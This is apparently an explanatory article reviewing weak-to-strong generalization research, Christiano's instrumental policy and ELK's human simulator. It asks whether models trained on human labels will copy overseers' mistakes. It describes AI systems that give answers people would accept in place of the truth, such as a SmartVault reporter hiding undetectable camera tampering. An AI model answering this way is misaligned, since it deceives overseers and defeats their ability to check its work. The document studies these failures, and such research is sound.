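# Human simulators in pretrained models, and whether weak-to-strong experiments overstate generalization

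## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine-learning model trains on the answers of a less capable supervisor and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, study it because people may have to train systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. In the usual experiment, a small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one stands in for the future system. Researchers train the large model on the small model's answers and measure its accuracy. The large model usually becomes more accurate than its supervisor, but it is disputed whether it would outperform a human supervisor by as much. Large language models learn from human writing, so they have had far more practice at predicting people than at predicting small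 language models. That practice may make it easier for them to copy a human supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and flawed labels

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large corpus. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which may number many billions, to make the text that actually followed a little more probable. No one marks the statements in the corpus as true or false, but the network still picks up a great deal of knowledge because knowledge helps with prediction. For example, learning physics helps it predict the next line of a correct physics solution, but it also learns to predict how a muddled forum post about physics will continue. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which can continue almost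 any document but does not readily follow instructions.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with a target output, called the label. The label for a yes-or-no question is the answer, and the label for a pair of chatbot replies may be which one a human rater preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of chat assistants use many such preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts which reply a rater would choose, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

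Training on human ratings relies on raters who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A rater cannot read it all and tell whether it follows the user's intentions, whether it is dangerous to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. The rater can still label the work, but some of the labels will be wrong. The errors will probably be systematic, since someone who cannot follow the code has to judge it by something else, such as how tidy it looks.

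Models may already be better than most human checkers at reviewing research papers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that a Claude model's reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every criterion and had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that another AI model did much of the judging, and that the human editors who also judged had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

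### The experiment

Burns and colleagues kept the structure of this problem and replaced the human with a small model. For each task they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the *weak supervisor*. They then ran it on a fresh set of examples and kept its answers, errors included, as labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels. This model is the *strong student*.
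3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do at the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The researchers then test all three models on the same questions and score them against the correct answers. They also use correct answers to create the weak supervisor. Someone supervising a superhuman system would not have such answers.

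The models came from a single family with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. The researchers used three kinds of task: 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis, which they recast as two-way choices; chess puzzles, in which the model had to produce the best first move; and reward modelling on the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

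To compare results across tasks, the paper introduced a measure called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

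PGR is easy to misread because it is a ratio. In the case just given, a student with a respectable PGR of 0.5 still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small differences in accuracy change PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 64%, one more correct answer in a hundred raises PGR by 0.25.

### What the experiments found

In the 2023 experiments, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing of models. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and closer to a quarter with the very smallest supervisors. On chess, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors. With the same chess supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap than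 smaller ones. On reward modelling, students recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The reward modelling result deserves more weight than the headline figure for language tasks, because reward modelling is the task closest to what developers do when they train an assistant. Burns and colleagues similarly concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also improved results on language tasks by adding a *confidence loss*, a training term that reinforces the student's confident answers even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. It raised recovery across the widest gap in model size from about 25% to nearly 80%, though no method in the paper helped in every setting.

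The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with eight billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21 of 25 language datasets. The other four were uninformative because every model, including the supervisor, scored nearly perfectly.

Some more recent results are much higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models and a set of human preferences between chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous research agents for a combined 800 hours, reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the agents'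 best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, two tasks the agents had not used to develop it.

These scores show that a student can recover nearly all of the gap, but they are weaker evidence that a human overseer could make it do so. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR score each time, so their search for a method relied on the correct answers even though they never saw them. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's own judgments was too crude, and they tested only that one method.

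### One hundred questions

It is a little odd that weak-to-strong training works. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that training pushes the student to fit the weak labels, yet the student does more than imitate them.

An overseer answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A student model would get 95 right if it were trained on correct labels, so 95 is its ceiling. The student instead trains on the overseer's answers to many similar questions and is then tested on these 100, without having seen the overseer's answers to them.

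In training, the student may learn the task, which is to judge whether a statement is true, or it may learn to answer each question as the overseer would. It scores 95 in the first case, for a PGR of 1, and 80 in the second, for a PGR of 0.

Training can score the two students only against the overseer's answers. The student that learned to predict the overseer matches all 100. The student that learned the task can match at most 85, counting the 80 that the overseer got right and up to 5 that both got wrong. The student that is worse at the task therefore scores higher on the measure that training improves. As EleutherAI puts it, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at predicting its labels.

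The experiments rest on the hope that the student already knows how to do the task. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to get the model to report this. EleutherAI compares the student's learning to Bayesian statistics, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The labels are stronger evidence for "answer as the supervisor would" than for "answer correctly". But a pretrained model may start out so much closer to answering correctly that a limited amount of fine-tuning isn't enough to make it imitate the supervisor instead. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data and no limit on how closely the student fits it, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

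The kind of mistake the overseer makes also matters. If its 20 errors were random slips, nobody could predict which new questions it would get wrong, and the best guess at its answer to any question would be the correct answer. Learning to predict the overseer would then be the same as learning the task. The two differ only when the errors follow a pattern that the student can pick up, for instance when the overseer shares a common misconception or is taken in by confident prose. To reproduce the overseer's mistakes on new test questions, a student has to have learned something about how the overseer goes wrong, because memorized training labels won't help.

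### Having a human model and answering as a human simulator

When the overseer is a person, a pretrained network has usually learned a good deal of this already. What it has learned about how people think and answer is its *human model*. A *human simulator* is something else, a way of answering: the network outputs what a person would say, even where its own information shows that the person would be wrong. (The term comes from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and others.)

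Having a human model, which predicts what people would say, is different from being a human simulator, which answers as they would. Suppose a well-trained model is asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains. It can predict that many people will say yes, and it can also have learned from the neuroscience in its training data that they are wrong. If it replies that the claim is false but widely believed, it has used its human model without acting as a human simulator. It acts as a human simulator if it replies "yes" because the overseer would have said yes. Any network that learns from human text will have some human model, and it would be of little use without one because it could hardly work out what a user was asking for. Evidence that models predict people well therefore does not by itself show that they will answer as people do. Fine-tuning must also lead them to use the human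 model as the source of their answers.

In the 100-question example, the human simulator and the student that learned the task both give the right answer to at least 75 of the 80 questions that the overseer got right, and they may agree on all 80. The important difference is in their answers to the other 20, which the overseer would struggle to detect because the simulator's wrong answers look right to the overseer.

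When a small language model supervises a larger one, the counterpart of the human simulator is a student that answers as the small model would. It is much less clear how a student would learn to do this than how it would learn to imitate a person. Its pretraining corpus contains vast numbers of people's opinions, arguments and errors, but little or nothing about which film reviews a particular half-billion-parameter network classifies as favourable. Burns and colleagues recognized this problem in their design and wrote that it "may inflate generalization performance today". If small models are harder to imitate than the people they stand in for, some of the measured success comes from the choice of supervisor.

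## The case that a superhuman model will copy its human overseers

The worry that a model will imitate its overseers predates the weak-to-strong experiments. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, described it in three blog posts in 2021 and then, with two colleagues, in a long report that December. These works contain no experiments. Christiano reasons from what a very capable network would have to represent to do its job, and asks what it would learn if people then trained it to answer their questions.

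### Two ways to answer a question

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano (2021) imagines a model that takes in a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers after the events have happened. To match those answers, the model needs a good internal picture of the world, or world model, which it could turn into words in two ways.

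Under the *intended policy*, the model finds the relevant fact in its world model and states it in ordinary language. Under the *instrumental policy*, it uses the same world model to predict what the people who write the training answers would say, and gives that as its answer. Suppose the world model implies that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and will hide it well. When someone asks about Alice, a model following the intended policy mentions the blackmail, while one following the instrumental policy gives the answer of a person who has been fooled.

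In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano widens the second definition to cover any policy that games the loss function, the score that training is designed to minimize. If developers rewarded answers that people rate highly, instead of answers that match human ones, the instrumental policy would produce whatever people would rate highly. It would still go wrong wherever people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

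One reader objected that there may be no "real" answer distinct from the human one, since people decide what counts as an answer. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but thought the distinction was clear enough in the cases that matter. If a model has worked out that an intruder entered a data centre and altered the surveillance logs, but reports that no one entered, everybody can recognize that the report is wrong.

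### Why predicting people may be easier to learn

Christiano gives two reasons to expect the instrumental policy. The first is that it may be much simpler, because most of it already exists. A world model good enough to forecast Alice's evening includes English-speaking people, so the network can predict their answers just by pointing to the part of that model that represents what ends up in the training set. Translating would require separate rules that connect the network's internal concepts to words, and the meanings of words are too detailed for short rules to capture. Christiano wrote in a comment that "the model already contains human-predictors", so it would be inefficient to build extra machinery for the same job.

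As an illustration, he supposes that the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, the translating machinery another 10,000, and the machinery for looking up human answers only 1,000. Both policies need the world model, so the trillion bits cancel out. If training favours simple solutions, with each extra bit halving a solution's initial plausibility, the instrumental policy starts out $2^{9{,}000}$ times more plausible than the intended one.

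The second reason applies even if honest answering is the simpler policy. As in the 100-question example, a policy that predicts people's mistakes fits their answers better than one that answers correctly. This advantage grows with every answer collected, while any initial preference for honesty stays fixed.

A rough calculation shows how this works. Reverse Christiano's figures, so that honest answering starts 9,000 bits ahead, and take the overseer who gets 20 questions in 100 wrong. A policy that always answers correctly, and allows for a 20% error rate in the labels, still cannot tell which labels will be wrong. Information theory puts the cost of that uncertainty at

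$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits per label.}$$

A policy that predicts the overseer perfectly incurs no penalty on the labels, so it makes up the 9,000 bits after about 12,500 labels, and its advantage grows with each further label. If the overseer errs on only 1% of questions, the honest policy's penalty drops to about 0.08 bits per label and the crossover moves to roughly 110,000 labels, so more careful labelling delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. Christiano similarly concludes that if people keep collecting data and do nothing clever about their mistakes, training will converge to the instrumental policy, however strong the initial preference for honesty.

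The argument from simplicity is weaker than the argument from mistakes. It assumes that training selects solutions by how many bits each takes to write down, but another reader pointed out that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, does not work that way. The argument from mistakes requires only enough data and errors that follow a pattern. Christiano also proposed a training procedure meant to cancel the instrumental policy's advantage in simplicity, but a follow-up post from joint work with him, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies numerous problems with it.

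Training on free-text answers also encourages a model to simulate people, because most questions have many correct answers that differ only in wording. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* noted that a model trained to reproduce a human's answer has to predict how that person would phrase it, which takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. Christiano agreed that training would not favour honest answering without some clever change. In the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, the student only chooses between two options, so it doesn't have to predict anyone's phrasing.

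Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this concern. From seven years of conversations, Christiano got the impression that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to make capable models report what they believe. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the approach. He differed from them mainly over method, since he wanted to find the simplest hard case before deciding that the problem was hard.

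### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to run the actuators, so an AI system runs them. The system is built around a *predictor*, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches many possible action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video should rate well.

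The people rating the video, however, can't see the room directly. One of the sequences might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone, and the video would look perfect. But a predictor that gets the video right must somehow have represented the tampering, since the tampering is why the camera shows a diamond. The network therefore already contains the information the owner needs.

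To find out what the predictor knows, the developers add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes that people fully understand. For example, they could have a weak AI control the actuators, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious to anyone watching. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when the plans become too sophisticated for people to follow.

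Whether it does depends on what it has learned. For concreteness, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how probable each variable's values are, given the variables that point to it. Given the footage and the actions, these rules determine how probable every value of the other variables is. They assume that the people who label the scenes also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

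The *direct translator* is a reporter that arrives at what the person should believe by converting the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the diamond among the points in space and sets the person's location variable to match. The *human simulator* arrives at what the person would believe, by making the inference a person would make on seeing the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part. It ignores everything else the predictor has worked out.

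The two reporters would answer the question about the diamond as follows:

| What happens | What people watching conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief visibly swaps it for a fake | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera undetectably | It is there | No | Yes |

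Only the first three situations belong in the training set, because people would mislabel the fourth. Both reporters get a perfect score on those three. *ELK prize results*, a later Alignment Research Center page on the same problem, compares a world where the diamond is safe with a world where it is gone and the video is identical. The simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while the translator's answers differ.

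The owner wants to use the reporter to reject bad plans. If the reporter is a human simulator, a plan that would fool people also passes the check, so the system again favours plans that tamper with the camera.

### When the labels contain an error

If the labels are perfect, the two reporters get the same training score, and the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. A single labeling mistake is enough to give the simulator the better score. Suppose the training set includes a scene of undetectable tampering, and a person labels the diamond as safe. Only the simulator reproduces that label. Christiano and colleagues observe that, because people produced the labels, the simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

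They nevertheless assume error-free labels for most of their analysis. They think that careful labelling could make errors very rare, and that a training method which preferred the translator with perfect labels would also tolerate a few mistakes. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable, but if it takes a billion examples and none may be wrong, the rate has to be about one in a billion.

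The assumption that labels are nearly error-free doesn't hold in weak-to-strong experiments, where the supervisor gets a substantial share of them wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier described much the same problem, put more weight on label errors. According to Christiano and his co-authors, Yudkowsky seemed tentatively optimistic about handling these errors in contemporary systems but expected trouble from sufficiently powerful ones, because the best possible predictor of the labels will always involve a model of the person who gives them.

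Even with perfect labels, training might favor the simulator over the translator, because the translator could be more complex. One would expect the translator to be simpler, since it needs only a recipe for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the recipe gets longer as the predictor's Bayes net gets larger and less like a person's, with no obvious limit, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the person.

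Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, but their imaginary humans see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift. To locate an object, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so a pattern with twice as many cells needs a description about twice as long. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

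Christiano and his co-authors reject a training method once they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, whether or not that case is likely. Their examples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. They also think large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, in which case translation might be fairly easy.

### Reusing a model of people that already exists

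In these examples the reporter has to build its model of human reasoning from scratch. With a real predictor, it would not have to do most of that work. In an appendix on weight-sharing (using the same parameters for two purposes), Christiano and colleagues grant that a predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that the reporter could plausibly reuse it. This reuse "seems almost inevitable" if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. Christiano mainly had this case in mind when he wrote about human-predictors earlier in the year.

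They still set aside the case where the reporter draws on the predictor's knowledge of people, for reasons of research strategy. Even if someone found a way to prevent this, the reporter could still learn to model people by itself, and this could still be simpler than translating, as in the Game of Life. Preventing that would require a method that relies on something other than simplicity. Since the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects, the authors consider the self-taught one the harder problem and prefer to work on it. It is also more general, because it can arise even if the predictor knows nothing about people.

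They also doubt that reuse would help the translator. Some of their counterexamples depend on a predictor that is very simple to describe, and a predictor that includes a model of people cannot be all that simple. One of their proposed training methods rewards a reporter for helping to describe the predictor compactly, so the extra material about people might give the translator more to help describe. But both reporters fully determine how people answer questions, so both help equally with that material, and the simulator is still the shorter of the two.

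A reporter that learns from fewer examples gives people fewer chances to make labelling errors, so faster learning is normally an advantage. Sharing parameters between the reporter and the predictor is one way to speed up learning, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" advises against it because the sharing could itself bias the reporter towards imitating people.

Reuse is the case that matters most for weak-to-strong experiments. In Christiano's example, the instrumental policy takes only 1,000 bits because the people who write the answers are already in the world model. A small supervising model is not, so a student could imitate it only by learning its habits from the labels. A large network could do this given enough answers, but fine-tuning usually involves a limited number of labels, which might be enough to select an existing predictor but too few to build a new one. If students always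 had to learn to simulate their supervisor from scratch, it would make little difference whether the supervisor was a person or a small model, and the experiments would be a fair test in this respect. The argument that they overstate generalization therefore depends on reuse, which ARC regarded as the easier case to block.

### When the failure should appear

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), the third of the posts, Christiano writes that the instrumental policy will eventually be a severe problem, but that he does not think it will come up for systems that existed then, like GPT-3. He expected experiments to run into more ordinary failures of generalization first.

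The post proposes an experiment on a model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Researchers would train it to answer English questions about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences, then ask about something they had left out of the training, such as whether the speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must recognize tone to predict French text well, but it might not report the tone it recognizes. Researchers who know no French could still train it to give answers about tone that at least sound plausible. The two main possibilities would then be that the model answers truthfully about tone or that it has learned to make up convincing answers. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

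He also said in advance how he would interpret the outcome. If the models generalized well, he would see the instrumental policy as the main remaining reason for pessimism, and he thought this result should eventually make pessimists "lighten up". Models that learned to bluff and did not later answer honestly would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views. He would be sceptical of anyone who accepted such a failure in current models but expected future ones to do better merely because they were smarter.

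This makes the view rather hard to test with small models, since under it they should mostly not show the failure. But the exemption covered systems like GPT-3, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Christiano did not say how capable a model would have to be for the problem to appear.

His biggest concern about the experiment was the pretraining data. People often answer questions about French honestly in writing, and they seldom bluff convincingly about it at length. A model could therefore find honest answers easy because of this writing, which wouldn't exist for tasks that no human understands. He suggested using other domains, such as the video game StarCraft, where a system that plays the game would have to explain what is going on with no writing about StarCraft in its pretraining data.

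### From human overseers to small models

Two years later, Burns and colleagues applied the argument to their own experiments, under the name *imitation saliency*. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, especially if developers continue to train them on human data. If people naively train such a model on human labels, it "might simply imitate the weak supervisor" and perform at a human level when it is capable of more. They cite ARC's work for this point and, in a footnote, equate imitation of the supervisor with learning the human simulator.

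A future superhuman model would have practiced imitating humans during pretraining, whereas the students in the experiments had no such practice at imitating their supervisors. Larger students even copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Imitation could therefore be a major problem when the overseer is human, even if it is a minor one in the experiments.

Burns and colleagues explain the difference by salience, meaning how easily training can draw on something the network already represents. A future model will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, while a present-day student may have no features that would help it imitate a small model. The idea is intuitive but imprecise, and they list defining salience well as an open question. They ran some tests with labels that were artificially easy to copy, but otherwise left it to future work to measure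 any inflation in their results.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also describes *pretraining leakage*, a problem close to Christiano's concern about French. Many of the paper's tasks probably appear in the pretraining corpus in some form. Simple science questions and their answers, for instance, are all over the internet. The correct answers would therefore be easier to draw out of a student than superhuman knowledge, which no one has written down. Leakage and imitation saliency both make the results look too good, but they need different corrections. Using a task that never appeared in pretraining would remove the leakage, but the supervisor could still be a small model that the student would struggle to imitate.

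Researchers have continued to raise the issue. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) lists as a limitation that a strong model could learn to imitate a weak model's errors when they are easy to learn, and adds that the weak model's misalignment could pass to the strong one in the same way.

The whole argument can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A model pretrained on human writing becomes very good at predicting what people will say, including what they will get wrong.
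2. It does not become nearly as good at predicting what a particular small network will say.
3. When people label work that they cannot reliably judge, their errors follow patterns that such a model can predict. Predicting the overseer then fits the labels better than answering correctly does.
4. Fine-tuning leads to imitation more readily when the network already contains a predictor of the supervisor that it can reuse.
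5. The more closely a student imitates its supervisor's errors, the less of the performance gap it recovers.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, a strong model will improve less on a human supervisor than on an equally accurate small model, and experiments with small supervisors overstate weak-to-strong generalization.

ARC's original worry does not depend on the second premise. A superhuman model might copy its human overseers even if it could copy small networks just as easily, but then the experiments would already show the full extent of the problem. The fourth premise matters most, because a model can predict people extremely well and still answer from its own knowledge. Christiano and his co-authors support this premise with an argument about which policy is simpler, and that argument depends on how neural networks learn.

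## Two opposing views: the task is easier to learn than the overseer, and a pretrained model contains only simulated people

People reject this argument for two different reasons. Optimists about generalization think a capable model already knows how to do the task, so fine-tuning will bring out that knowledge more easily than it will teach the model to reproduce its overseer's mistakes. Others think a pretrained model has learned only to simulate the people who write text, so it has no beliefs of its own to report.

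### Optimism about generalization

Optimists think the student mainly learns from the supervisor's labels which of its existing abilities to use, and that this takes little information. Copying the supervisor's mistakes takes more, because the student has to do the task and also learn where this particular supervisor goes wrong. Christiano describes a similar hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that answering honestly is a natural thing for the network to learn if there is some simple way to put its picture of the world into words.

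Burns and colleagues found some support for this in their own models. On seven of the language tasks, they put five correctly answered examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. With the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples are far too few to teach a task from scratch, so the models must largely have known how to do it already.

They also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from a network's internal activity. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the base model, 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, and 82% after fine-tuning on correct labels. So training on partly wrong answers had made the right answers easier to find inside the network. But the probes were noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers, so those answers did not reflect all the information the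 researchers could find in the students.

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a more general reason to expect a pretrained model to contain the right concept. A *natural abstraction* is a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant to other things far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone across a field, because noise in between wipes out their effects. A network cannot track every molecule, so it needs summaries such as "tree" to predict well. Networks of many designs, trained on different data, represent trees in a simple way, sometimes with a single neuron.

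Wentworth thought the same might be true of human values. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of them. He later explained that he meant the things people value, and that he was agnostic about values themselves. Suppose developers fine-tune such a network on noisy data about what people want. The data only record what the labellers said, but the network already has a concept of what people want, and this concept predicts the labels fairly well. If the labels are too noisy for the network to learn how the labellers produced them, it may keep using the concept. The same reasoning applies to any task the network already understands, so Wentworth was roughly describing weak-to-strong generalization, three years before the OpenAI experiments.

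The approach works only if the labels are good enough to pick out the right concept but too poor to reveal the process that generated them. Wentworth warned that no labels may meet both conditions. He gave the approach a 10–20% chance of working even if the network represents human values simply, and about 10% overall. He mostly feared that developers would keep whichever systems appeared to work, and so select for appearing to work.

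### When the network already has a model of people

The optimist's point about extra work is much stronger when the supervisor is a small model than when it is a person. In the earlier calculation, where honest answering started 9,000 bits ahead, imitation needed about 12,500 labels to catch up. That calculation reasonably describes a student that has to learn a small network's tendencies from scratch.

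With a human overseer, most of that material is already in the network, and training only has to specify what sort of person is answering. Suppose this takes 100 bits. Individuals are less predictable than types, so suppose also that knowing the type removes only a third of the uncertainty about which labels are wrong. That saves about 0.24 bits per label, which offsets the initial 100 bits after roughly 400 labels. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the optimist cannot assume imitation is hard to learn when the network already contains most of what it requires.

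A reader of Wentworth's post similarly objected that a network that predicts text very well will probably have a concept of what people value, but will also have several concepts of what different groups of people *say* they value. Because the labels come from what people say, one of these is likely to fit the labels better. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

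The optimist can still argue that students learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later, so developers could stop training in time. Some evidence from the reward modelling experiments supports this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at its best moment would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks, but they could identify that moment only by using the correct answers. These students started to copy their supervisor even though they had no ready-made way of predicting it. They might well start copying a human supervisor sooner, though we can't tell from these runs how much sooner.

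Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but this result is hard to interpret. An optimist would say that larger models copy less because they have learned the task better, in which case the trend should continue with human supervisors. It could equally be that pretraining on human text, however long it lasts, doesn't help a model predict a small network. In that case, the trend might reverse when the supervisor is a person.

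Another optimistic reply is that nobody would train a superhuman system this way. People asked to choose between two actions they could not understand would notice that they were choosing more or less at random, and would stop. They would do better to tell a model that already follows instructions what outcome they want. This reply has some merit, and random choices would at least be harmless to learn from, since they have no pattern to copy. An overseer who is confident but wrong is a harder case, because that person has no reason to stop. The model would also first have to learn to follow instructions from human feedback, some of which might contain the same confident mistakes.

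### When nobody knows the answer

Christiano worried that his French experiment would be too easy, because honest answers about French resemble the pretraining text more than convincing nonsense does. An optimist can use this to explain why models learn the intended behaviour easily, but the explanation only covers questions that somebody has been able to answer.

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* divides questions into those that people can answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those that careful people get wrong but a very thorough analysis can settle, and those that people never get right. Developers can train a model to answer the easier kinds accurately, but on questions that people never get right, they can only train it to give plausible answers. Christiano therefore thought it more informative to test whether a model generalizes across three to five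 broad categories than across a thousand, since success on many similar benchmarks is weak evidence about a single large jump in difficulty.

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment in which the student's pretraining data did not include the answers. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. The students became far more accurate than AlexNet. Because their pretraining had included no labels, this is good evidence for something like natural abstractions. But the categories were ones that people use and recognize, so the experiment provides little evidence that the same would happen with a concept no human has.

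Natural abstractions might still cover such concepts, because the theory is about which information matters at a distance, not what people have noticed. A superhuman system's best concepts could then be ones that people would recognize once someone explained them. Optimists need this to be true for the hardest questions, and their evidence from language tasks is not relevant to that.

### The view that there are only simulated people

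Because pretraining rewards a network for predicting false statements as well as true ones, some writers describe a base model as a simulator. They compare it to the laws of physics, which govern everything that people do but do not hold anyone's opinions. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the material. In the same way, a wrong answer from a base model may tell us about the character that the prompt brought up and very little about what the network could do with a different prompt. (This use of "simulator" is broader than "human simulator", which is one particular way of answering questions.)

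If the strong form of this view is right, a direct translator has nothing to translate. Someone searching a base model for hidden knowledge would find only models of the processes by which people produce text, including individual authors, groups of editors revising an encyclopedia article, and fictional characters as their authors would write them. The closest thing to truth would be something like the considered opinion of all writers taken together, which the network adjusts to fit the biases of whoever it is predicting. The SmartVault problem assumes a single system with one body of knowledge, whereas a base model would have many characters who know different things.

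In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how such a network could tell truth from falsehood. Reliable sources tend to share a style and many beliefs. A network can therefore group them into a *persona*, a cluster of writers with features in common, and predict what a writer of that kind would say about a new subject.

To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions about popular misconceptions, then asked it other questions on unrelated facts. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. (Human judges found a rise from 32% to 58%.) Fine-tuning on false answers cut the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. Learning that blood type does not affect personality gives a model no information about the climate,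 so the training must have changed something more general, such as which kind of writer the model imitates.

The result is less conclusive than it looks because many of the questions contain a false assumption, so a model could score higher just by saying "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training small networks from scratch on arithmetic equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some agents were nearly always truthful. When the network was given a new agent's truthful equations for three operators, it predicted that the agent would also use a fourth truthfully. In another version, each of the main agents was truthful about a different pair of operators, and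 the network did not generalize this way, even though its training data included true equations for every operator. The researchers infer that a model will not generalize truthfulness to contexts where its training data contain no true statements. If so, labels could elicit an expert's answers, but not answers beyond any expert's ability.

### What fine-tuning on a supervisor's mistakes would select

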